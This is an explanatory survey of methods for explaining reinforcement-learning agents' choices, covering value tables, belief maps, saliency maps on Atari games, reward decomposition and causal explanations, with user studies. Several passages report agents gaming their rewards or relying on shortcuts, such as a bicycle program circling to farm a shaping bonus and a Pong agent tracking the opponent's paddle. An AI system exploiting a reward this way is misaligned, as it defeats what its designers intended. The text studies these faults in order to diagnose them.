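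Values can help explain why a program behaves strangely rather than working properly. Klassen's slides describe a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designers add 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward therefore earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the program can gain 1 point each time it rides forward and back, and can repeat this forever. In the late 1990s Randløv and Alstrøm trained a more complicated bicycle program with similar rewards, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. An observer might have suspected a fault in the steering or the learning method. The explanation "Circling had the highest value" rules out both and directs the engineer to the mistake in the reward function. Potential-based shaping fixes the mistake by subtracting an extra 3 for each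 move back, so a move forward and back totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without any bonus.

Another such foil is "rather than acting at random". Some programs still try random actions after training. If a program picks at random one time in ten, it is informative to learn that a particular action had the highest value and wasn't picked at random. The answer can also be false, as it was for the actor that left the umbrella at home on a dark morning.

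The values can also be used to predict what would happen if the rewards changed. Setting out is worth 2 more than staying. If the designers introduce a toll for leaving the depot and retrain the program, it should still set out if the toll is less than 2, and stay if it is more. That threshold could not be found from a record of everything the van has done. The gaps between values can also be used to choose which moments of a program's behavior to show people. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a system by Amir and Amir that selected video clips of a program playing Pacman at the moments where the values of the available actions differed most. People who saw these clips could judge which of three programs played better.

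The defence also partly weakens the arguments about reward. Zero reward functions are a problem for someone who sees only the behaviour, but a program's designers have its reward function in a file. Values also contain more information than behaviour. Given the table and the road map, one can calculate the reward for setting out by subtracting the best value at the fork from the value of setting out: 2 − 1 = 1. Shaping does not change the differences between the values of actions in the same state. Setting out is worth 2 more than staying in all three columns, so an answer that compares the two actions remains correct after shaping, while one that quotes a single value does not.

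The argument from the two roads still holds. The gap of 2 between setting out and staying predicts behaviour, but it is the same whether the van is bound for the bridge or the tunnel. We therefore need to know what the 2 consists of to say what setting out was for.

### Learning a map of the future

Yau and colleagues therefore have the program learn a second table while it learns the first. For every state $s$ and action $a$, the *belief map* $H(s,a)$ lists all the state–action pairs of the problem, with an estimate of how often each will occur from now on if the program takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows its policy. Later occurrences count for less, in the same way as later rewards. The update follows Q-learning almost word for word:

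$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 for the state-action pair that just occurred and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest $Q$ in the next state $s'$. This rule adds $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, a record of which pair occurred, where Q-learning adds the reward.

The van starts with all tables at zero, uses a learning rate of 0.5, and makes two trips over the bridge. After the first trip, the value of setting out is 0.5, and its map has 0.5 for "set out". At the fork, the value of taking the bridge is also 0.5, and its map has 0.5 for "bridge". On the second trip, the value of setting out rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, and its map now has 0.75 for "set out" and 0.25 for "bridge". Each of these steps earns a reward of 1, so the map entries multiplied by their rewards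 add up to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which equals the value of setting out.

The agreement is no coincidence. Yau and colleagues call a map consistent with the values if multiplying each expected occurrence by its reward and adding everything up gives back the value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} H(s,a)[\tilde s,\tilde a]\;R(\tilde s,\tilde a)$$

Their second theorem is that if this holds at the start of training, it holds after every update. Multiplying both sides of the update for $H$ by the rewards and summing gives the Q-learning rule from the umbrella example, because the term that records what just happened becomes the reward $r$ and each $H$ becomes the corresponding $Q$. Tables of zeros are consistent, so training can safely start from them. For the proof to work, both rules must use the same learning rate and the same $a^*$, and the state and action must determine the reward. If the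 reward also depends on chance, the two sides agree only on average.

With enough training, the map for setting out in the program that prefers the bridge approaches 1 for "set out", 1 for "bridge" and 0 for "tunnel". In the other program, the numbers for bridge and tunnel are swapped. Both maps add up to a value of 2, but they also show which road each program prefers, which the values alone do not. However, if a program's preference had switched back and forth during training, its map could end up with a blend of both roads.

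Blackjack, one of Yau and colleagues' test problems, shows what such a map looks like when chance plays a part. The player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over, and at each turn either takes another card ("hits") or stops ("sticks"). Suppose that the program holds 13, the dealer's visible card is a 10, every card is always equally likely to come next, and the program hits up to 16 and sticks from 17. A correct map for hitting, which can be worked out by hand, shows that the program will go over 21 about 52% of the time and end on 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21 a little under 10% of the time each. A single value for hitting would hide this spread, which a card player would want to know. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the dealer's hand never changed in the published maps. This is probably because the program sees only the dealer's face-up card, which stays the same until the player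 has finished.

The maps grow quickly with the size of the problem. The usual version of the taxi problem has 500 states and 6 actions, so the table of values has 3,000 entries and the maps together have 9 million (3,000 × 3,000). For larger problems, Yau and colleagues used neural networks to estimate the maps, but the consistency theorem then no longer applies, because two networks can make different errors. On a task where the program balances a pole on a moving cart, the maps from a deep Q-network were fuzzier, and a reviewer asked what to conclude from that.

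The same reviewer also asked what a map learned in training adds, since one could simply let the program drive in a simulator and watch where the van goes. After reading Yau and colleagues' reply, the reviewer understood that the map can differ from the simulation when the world the program learned in differs from the actual world. Suppose that the bridge closes after training ends. A simulation of today's roads would show the van driving to the fork and stopping at a barrier, which makes setting out look pointless. The map would still have a 1 for the bridge, which explains why the program gives setting out a value of 2. The reply included one constructed example of such a mismatch, but the NeurIPS meta-reviewer still faulted the paper for not showing that mismatches occur in realistic settings.

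Another reviewer asked how anyone could check that the maps show what a program is really doing, and suggested using them to change its behaviour. That would not work directly, because the program uses $Q$ to choose and never uses $H$. A belief map, like a critic, is therefore not part of the computation behind a choice. But it is more than an explanation invented afterwards, because it adds up the same experiences, with the same weights, that produced the values in $Q$, and so shows what the value of 2 was made from.

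### Simulating the consequences

Two years earlier, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) had used the approach that the reviewer proposed in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their method simulates what will follow from a program's policy and reports it to the user. This family of methods has since grown, and Saulières counts 17 works that explain an action by the states it leads to, more than for any other way of explaining actions by their expected outcomes.

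Their example is a program that has to cross a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, rather than right as far as the wall and then up. The foil here is a whole course of action, and van der Waa and colleagues turn it into a policy that can be simulated. They add a bonus to the program's learned values for the actions the user has in mind, just large enough to make those actions win:

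$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ contains the learned values, $Q_I$ the bonuses and $Q_f$ the values of the foil policy. The bonuses fade with distance from the current state, so the simulated program follows the user's suggestion at first and then gradually returns to the choices it learned. A model of the environment, which may itself be learned, predicts the states each policy leads to. A set of classifiers translates the states along both paths into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur on only one path.

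This explanation is much easier to read than a belief map and gives the user a much wider choice of foils, but it is also further from what the program computes. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the program has no concept of a monster trying to stop it, only coordinates and numerical rewards. The classifiers supply the concepts, and people decide which outcomes the explanation presents as good or bad. "It went up to avoid the monster" may therefore be an excellent justification of the route without being the reason the program chose it.

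In a pilot study, 82 people compared pairs of sample explanations for the grid and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to favour explanations of the program's overall strategy over explanations of single actions, and explanations with plenty of information over sparse ones. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best next step in such a simple grid was mostly obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study measured which explanations people liked, and those may not be the ones that would help them predict what the program does.

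In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out another weakness. The method usually follows only the most likely course of events, which can leave out most of what might happen when chance matters. In the blackjack hand, the program has 13, and the most likely next card is one worth 10, with a 4 in 13 chance, which takes it over 21. The explanation would then be that the program hits and loses. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the option of keeping all the possible paths, which would avoid this problem but make the explanation longer.

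Ruggeri and colleagues prefer to split a value by time. Their method estimates the average of the possible outcomes at each future step, and it learns these estimates from experience, without a model of the environment. A user can compare the estimates for the chosen action and a foil step by step. The list of steps has to end somewhere, but if it is long enough, the omitted part is small. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, everything after step 50 can change the value by at most about 0.05. Towers and colleagues similarly train a program to predict its next several rewards one by one, and other researchers split values by type of reward.

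This information shows whether the 8.1 comes from an immediate gamble or a distant prize. It doesn't help with the van, because both roads give a reward of 1 followed by another 1. Ruggeri and colleagues' method can also estimate the probability of an event at each step. This would distinguish the two programs if the event were "the van is on the bridge", but the user has to choose the event in advance.

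## Atari agents and maps of what they look at

The only input to the van's program was whether the van was at the depot or the fork. A program that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels, and people who watch it usually want to know which of them matter. A *saliency map* is a picture of the screen, coloured by how strongly each part affects the program's output. The network receives the whole screen at once, so people are speaking loosely when they say, as they often do, that such a map shows what the program looks at or attends to. Most of the examples come from the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console on which researchers first showed what deep reinforcement learning could do.

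### Blurring the screen

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained programs with A3C, with one network producing both the actor's probabilities and the critic's value estimate. To find out how much a spot on the screen mattered, they blurred a small region around it, ran the network again and measured how much the output changed. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add new edges that might affect the output.

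The altered frame for a spot with coordinates $(i,j)$ is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$I_t$ is the current frame and $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it. $M(i,j)$ is a mask that is largest at the chosen spot and fades to 0 around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near the spot and unchanged elsewhere. The spot's score is then

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

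$I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame altered. $\pi_u$ is a list of raw numbers, one per action, which the actor's final step converts into probabilities. Suppose the numbers for left, right and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a blur changes them to 1.4, 1.3 and 0.5. The score is half the sum of the squared differences, ½ × (0.36 + 0.09) = 0.225. Greydanus and colleagues calculated this score at every fifth pixel and coloured the screen blue where it was high. They did the same for the critic's estimate $V$ in red.

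Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the map doesn't show whether a spot favoured left or right. A high score also doesn't mean that the action would have been different. After the wet evening, for example, the umbrella program takes the umbrella whether the morning is clear or dark. Its estimates are −1 for carrying and −1.305 for leaving on a clear morning, and −1 and −3.6 on a dark one. The formula turns these estimates into a score of ½ × 2.295², or about 2.6, for the sky, which would make it the brightest thing on the map.

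### The tunnel through the bricks

In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and earns points for each brick the ball knocks out. Strong programs often knock a tunnel through one side of the wall. The ball then gets behind the bricks and scores quickly by bouncing between them and the ceiling. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic's map was nearly dark at one moment, but 20 frames later the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for another 70 frames. They had expected likely places for a tunnel to be bright from early in the game. They concluded that the program enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

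The bright corner in the critic's map shows that the estimate of future reward had begun to depend on that part of the wall. This isn't evidence that the program had decided to dig, because the critic's estimate plays no part in picking actions. One would expect any accurate critic's estimate to depend on the corner when a tunnel is about to bring in points, whether the program aimed for the tunnel or the ball just kept landing there. In the maps that Greydanus and colleagues made at different stages of training, the actor's map came to centre on the ball and the paddle. The actor shares most of the critic's network, so the corner may have influenced the actions as well, but the critic's map can't show whether it did.

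Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of Pong has a similar gap. The program beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the program's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the program was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. However, the network also had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affected only the latest one, so the network may have worked out the ball's position from the earlier frames and used it.

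### A cue planted on purpose

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps in an experiment where they knew beforehand what the maps should show. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, which encoded the move that a strong "expert" program was most likely to make. They then trained new programs to predict the expert's move, and trained control programs the same way but with random hints. After 3 million frames, all the programs scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, showing that the programs with genuine hints depended heavily on the hint pixels.

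These programs learned by copying rather than from reward. They chose a move largely because the hint pixels pointed to it, so it would be wrong to explain the choice by saying that the move had the highest estimated value.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout programs, first without maps and then with them. Before seeing the maps, 15 students thought the program reading the hints had the more robust strategy, and 11 chose the control program. Afterwards, 8 chose the program reading the hints and 18 chose the control, and 5 students couldn't tell either time. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the same play a second time.

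### Testing the stories

Researchers rarely run experiments to check the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about program behaviour that relied on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims (87%) offered an explanation, and only three came with any further experimental evidence. Those three did not include any of the eight claims taken from Greydanus and colleagues, among them the claims about tunnelling and the Pong shot.

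Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that a program playing the submarine game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues doubt that any observation could refute this. By contrast, researchers who suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man program had memorised its routes could test the idea. They put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the program went past without eating it.

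Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which a researcher can change the state of the game directly. Moving the bricks creates a position that could occur in a game, whereas a blur creates a picture the game could never produce, and no one can predict how a network will respond to it. The team trained a program with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and tested three explanations of its behavior suggested by its maps.

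Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the Breakout program had learned to aim at tunnels by checking whether the bright area on the map moved with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became fainter on the map, and when they shifted them to the right, it became brighter. Mirroring the bricks did not mirror the pattern, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. This refutes the claim that the program aims at tunnels wherever they appear. It may still aim at them in the places where it usually digs them, since the experiment measured maps and not shots.

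In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The program may have used the score to track its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the program earned, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. For maps made by hiding whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.041 and 0.274, where 1 would be a perfect match. The map correctly showed that the program's play depended on the score, but it did not show how, since it looked much the same whether a change hurt the program's play a lot or a little.

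The last explanation was that the program watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Viewers had the impression that enemies looked brighter on the map when they were close to the player, but over 1,000 frames, brightness and distance were at most weakly related. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther away, brightness had almost no correlation with distance for any of the five enemies (−0.063 to 0.039).

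Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. A map can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs to be tested by an experiment on the game itself. Some kinds of map may still be better than others. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) judged maps by how well a program's actions could be reconstructed from them. On Atari games, methods that alter the input did better than the alternatives.

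### Depending on something and aiming at something

Even a map that passed every test would show only which inputs the output depends on, not what the program was trying to bring about. Suppose one Breakout program is rewarded for breaking bricks and another only for keeping the ball in play. When the ball is falling, both have to get the paddle under it, so their actors' maps could be the same. Their critics' maps would probably differ, because only the first program's future rewards depend on the bricks that are left. But a critic's map shows what a prediction depends on, and a program can predict a reward without having acted to get it.

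Greydanus and colleagues ended by saying that researchers would need many techniques to extract the "how" and "why" of policies. A later user study combined saliency maps with bars showing a strategy-game program's expected rewards.

Defenders of the maps can reply that the maps expose reliance on wrong cues, which may matter more to an engineer about to deploy a program than what the program is aiming at. The hint pixels support this reply, and researchers later applied attribution, the general term for tracing an output to parts of the input, to a program that plays the platform game CoinRun. But hint pixels are an easy case because they sit in a part of the screen where nothing relevant to the game should be.

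Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, describe a harder case. The opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. Their program reached the maximum score, and its map led people to think it understood that it should return the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, the program moved down and missed. It had been using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. A bright paddle on a map of Pong looks reasonable, so a viewer has no reason to suspect the shortcut. Giving programs a list of objects instead of raw pixels doesn't remove the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that it mainly helps when the game's appearance changes, and that shortcuts remain when the game's behaviour changes.

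### Better maps and better checks

Blurring one spot at a time can miss a cue. Suppose a network could read the ball's height equally well from the ball or from the opponent's paddle. Blurring either one would change nothing, because the other would still be visible, so the map would be dark in both places. Researchers can avoid this with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that covers every combination of visible and hidden features. Here the ball and the paddle would each get half the credit. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, and 20 features make more than a million, so in practice researchers have to approximate.

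*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes three things one might trace back to the input: the program's behaviour, the return it actually gets, and its prediction of that return. The bright corner in Breakout related to a prediction, but people took it to explain behaviour.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to what Atrey and colleagues asked for. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, follow the totals through training and test them by changing the game. In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the total saliency in programs trained with two value-based methods, DQN (the deep Q-network) and its variant QR-DQN, and about 20% in programs trained with two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO. If these figures reflect what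 the programs depend on, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the first group more. The DQN and QR-DQN programs lost nearly all their points after the change, while the others scored almost the same. Recolouring the score and the wall, which had little saliency, affected none of the programs.

Beylier and colleagues trace part of the dependence to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the value-based methods reuse in training. The buffer is the kind of difference that Lipton's condition requires for explaining why one program fails when the bricks change colour and another doesn't.

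In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues added a second, unrewarded ball to Pong. Saliency maps for programs trained with this ball still showed some saliency on it, and when the programs could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. The researchers repeated their main comparisons with three other kinds of saliency map and got consistent results. Their method requires someone to list the objects in advance, and it can miss relations between them, such as distance or speed.

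A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what a correct map of a trained network would look like. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in software so that researchers can calculate how a small change in any input affects the screen. Because they know all of the console's wiring, they can check the result. In Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon, a straightforward calculation gave the joystick an effect of exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitely small push doesn't change it. With a correction for this, the whole effect correctly fell on the cannon. So far they have explained only the console, not a program that learned to play on it.

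*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a choice by comparing states instead of drawing maps. In problems with a manageable number of states, it searches for all the connected variations of a state in which the program's action stays the same, and for the smallest changes that alter the action. The paper tests this on the taxi problem, with the taxi at the passenger's location and a trained program choosing to pick the passenger up. The action stayed the same in only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square, or the passenger to another stop, made the program drive instead. This exactly answers a question with a foil, "why pick up rather than drive on?" However, the method needs a state made of meaningful parts. On an Atari screen, the smallest change that alters the action may be a few pixels that mean nothing to a person.

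## A strategy-game agent that shows which rewards it expects

A saliency map can show that a choice depends on an enemy fort, but not whether the program attacks the fort to gain points or to protect a friend. If the program chooses by comparing values, engineers can find out by keeping the different kinds of reward separate during learning. Most reward functions already add several rewards together. In a racing game, for example, a program might earn points for getting closer to the goal and lose points for crashing, and the total alone doesn't show which of the two made it swerve. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned this idea into a method for explaining choices in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

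### One estimate for each type of reward

In *reward decomposition*, the program learns a separate estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type of reward $c$. It then chooses the action with the largest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

In an invented example, a program controls a tank and can attack either an enemy fort or an enemy tank threatening a friendly town. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to its own tank and to friends.

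| Type of reward | Attack fort | Attack tank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemies | 90 | 40 | +50 |
| Damage to itself | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| Damage to friends | −45 | −15 | −30 |
| Total | 25 | −5 | +30 |

The value-based answer is that the program attacks the fort because 25 is more than −5. The last column breaks the difference of 30 down by type of reward. Attacking the fort is better for two types and worse for the third, since it leaves the enemy tank free to fire on the town.

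Some games have more than ten types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter answer, the *minimal sufficient explanation*. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference for type $c$, the total disadvantage of the chosen action is

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

The explanation is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$. Adding advantages from the largest down until the sum exceeds $d$ gives this set. Here $d$ is 30, so the 50 points for damage to enemies are enough alone. The explanation is therefore that the program expects to do enough extra damage to enemies to outweigh the extra damage to friends.

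If the disadvantage were 55 instead of 30, the explanation would need both advantages, which add up to 60, because the larger one alone is worth only 50 and wouldn't outweigh the damage to friends. To show why every listed advantage is needed, Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set, the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh the listed advantages if any one of them were removed.

This explanation includes a foil, attacking the tank, and we can test it by changing the program's estimates. If we set the estimates for damage to enemies to zero, the totals become −65 for the fort and −45 for the tank, and the program attacks the tank. If we instead set the estimates for damage to itself to zero, it still attacks the fort. The expected damage to enemies is therefore an operative reason for the choice, at least in the limited sense that this number helped produce it. Nobody has shown that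 Fan Hui's account of move 37 identifies a reason in this sense.

### Faults that a total hides

The separate estimates have to describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this by using one next action, $a^+$, in the update for every type:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$, and $a^+$ is the action with the highest total in the next state. Adding up these updates across reward types gives ordinary Q-learning, much as the van's belief maps added up to its values. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when the estimates are stored in a table, each one approaches its correct value for the best policy with enough training.

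An earlier method, HRA, estimated each type of reward as if the program would next take the best action for that type. On a small grid with gold and treasure, a program trained this way stopped directly below a treasure chest and kept trying to move right, into a wall. Its separate estimates showed that it expected both the treasure and some gold elsewhere after any action except taking the treasure, which would end the game. The total was more than any single course of action could earn, because the gold was estimated as if the program would go for the gold next, and the treasure as if it would go for the treasure.

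The method also exposed a problem in Lunar Lander, a game in which a program must land a spacecraft. The program earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash, but it also receives shaping rewards for things like slowing down and approaching the landing pad. Near the ground, where the risk of a crash should matter most, the estimates for speed and distance almost entirely determined its choices. The designers' shaping rewards were affecting those choices because, unlike those in the van example, they weren't potential-based and so didn't cancel out in the comparison.

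In another case, the estimates for some penalties were large positive numbers, although penalties can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small errors early in training that later updates had amplified. The error could easily have been missed in a total value, which can correctly be positive.

### What 124 people understood

Specialists who already knew the reward function made these discoveries. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether reward decomposition also helps people who have never studied AI. They built a simple strategy game in which a program controls a tank and must attack one of four areas of the map each turn. The program learned from six types of reward, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

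All 124 participants saw the map, the program's action and the resulting score. One group saw only these, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing the expected reward of each type for each action, and a fourth saw both the saliency maps and the bars. The researchers made the saliency maps by changing whole objects, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and made separate maps for each bar. At each of 14 decision points, participants first predicted what the program would attack and then saw its choice and any explanation their group received.

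At the end, participants described in writing how the program made decisions. The researchers scored each description, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions for finer points and deductions for errors. Only the group that saw both the bars and the maps scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.005). When the researchers compared everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who had not, the bars also made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

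The scoring may have favoured the bars, however. One of the four basic ideas was that the program tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this had seen bars. The tutorial had told them that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, so some may have repeated the tutorial. The idea of maximising score is also little more than the value-based answer.

Predicting the program's next action was harder, and no group clearly improved over the session. At three decision points, the people with both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and those with none made the best. Some participants with both complained that there was too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. At another point, everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly. The program's own health mattered there,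 and the maps showed this better.

### Where the expected rewards come from

The bars also revealed a fault in the program. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, yet the finished program never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other target. Only eight participants mentioned this fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training method, SARSA, which learns the value of the policy in use during training, including its random actions. Late in training the program still chose at random one time in ten. Suppose that one of its four targets is always a friend, and that attacking the friend costs 100 points. Each future turn then has a 2.5% chance of an accident, which costs 2.5 points on average. With the program's discount factor of 0.9, these accidents add up to

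$$-2.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = -22.5$$

The program kept this estimate after training, when the random actions had stopped. The estimate could affect its choices, because an action that gets its own tank destroyed avoids the supposed accidents. The participant with the highest score concluded that the program attacked the strongest base to get itself destroyed and spare its friends. No experiment tested this. If the participant was right, the bars show the expected loss that favoured the attack, but they don't show that the program expected this loss because of a setting in the training program.

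The explanation also depends on how the designers divide the rewards. In the invented example, they could have combined damage to the tank and damage to friends into one type, "damage to our side". The difference for this type would be −20, which would hide that attacking the fort is safer for the program and worse for the town. If the values were exact, the program would make the same choices under either division. The categories help people because people chose them, but the program may distinguish situations quite differently.

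Many programs don't choose by comparing values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds separate estimates to actor-critic programs and uses them to diagnose problems in training. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) leave the finished program unchanged and train a second network to predict its future rewards by type. In one of their examples, a program that selects the quality of a streamed video chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another that looked very similar. A standard method that ranks inputs by importance listed the same inputs for both choices. The predicted rewards explained the difference better by showing that high quality was likely to make the video stall only in the first situation.

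This answer is useful to a network operator, but the second network plays no part in the choice. If we set its estimate for stalling to zero, the program will make the same choice. The explanation therefore describes the likely consequences of a choice, which may or may not be the reasons the program made it.

### Chains of causes in StarCraft II

Another way to explain an expected reward is to describe the events that lead to it. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did this for a program that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which it chooses among four actions and tracks nine quantities. They drew a graph by hand showing which quantities affect which others. Supply depots, for example, affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the player destroys. During training,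 their method estimated from the program's experience how strongly each action changes each quantity.

The method answers "why did you build a supply depot?" by following the graph from the action to the rewards and reporting the first and last steps. It answers "why not build barracks?" by comparing the current situation with one in which, according to the model, barracks would be the right choice. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the program has one supply depot, while the imagined situation has three. The resulting explanation gives neither number, only that the program prefers to have more depots because its goal is to destroy units and buildings. But barracks serve the same goal, so under Lipton's Difference Condition only the shortage of depots helps to explain the choice.

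The explanations helped people predict the program's actions. Madumal and colleagues split 120 participants into four groups of 30, showed them clips of the game and asked them to predict the program's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1. People given the causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 8.97 for people told only which quantity an action was likely to increase and 8.53 for people given no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant, but the scores were modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. People given a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than either of the other two groups. None of the explanations significantly increased trust, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that the program may not have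 been a trustworthy player.

The graph describes the game, and the program never uses it. The model predicted the StarCraft program's next action about 95% of the time, so it captured something about the program's behaviour. But a program could build depots at the right moments by learning a fixed construction order, without its network representing what depots are for.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from the transitions a program experiences in training, so nobody has to draw it by hand. In a StarCraft task, the learned graph showed that supply depots make it possible to build barracks and provide supplies for marines. It had no link between the number of workers and the money available later, because the program had rarely tried building more workers. A correct graph drawn by an expert would have included that link and hidden this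 gap in the program's experience.

People often explain an action by what it makes possible next. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants wrote 240 explanations of what StarCraft programs were doing, and most mentioned a later action, such as the attack that marines were being trained for. The paper adds these later actions to the causal explanations, using a network that learns which action tends to follow. In a study with 90 people, the new explanations did better than two alternatives. An action can regularly come before an attack without the program having chosen it for that purpose, so an explanation that resembles a plan doesn't show that the program had one.

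### When the rewards will arrive

The step-by-step predictions of Towers and colleagues divide a value by time instead of by type. Their example is a drone that can fly down to collect four coins, worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down is worth 3.52 and going up 3.26. Split by step, the two values are:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
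|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both routes bring a total of 4 points. The drone goes down because it collects the coins sooner that way, so the discount reduces their value less. With a discount factor of 1, the two routes would have equal value.

To learn such a list, the network has one output for each of the next several steps and one for all later steps. The first output learns from the reward just received. Each later output learns from the output one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. The outputs still add up to the ordinary value. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari programs this way with little loss of performance, and could then make separate saliency maps for rewards expected soon and rewards expected later.

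*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use such predictions to work out what a program is trying to achieve. It used four Ms. Pac-Man programs trained with different reward functions. One earned reward for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive, while the fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive. One hundred people saw explanations of the programs' choices and tried to identify the goal. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

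| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in similar situations during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward summaries mainly helped people identify the program whose goal was to lose a life, which they did 50.5% of the time. It was the only program with negative expected rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

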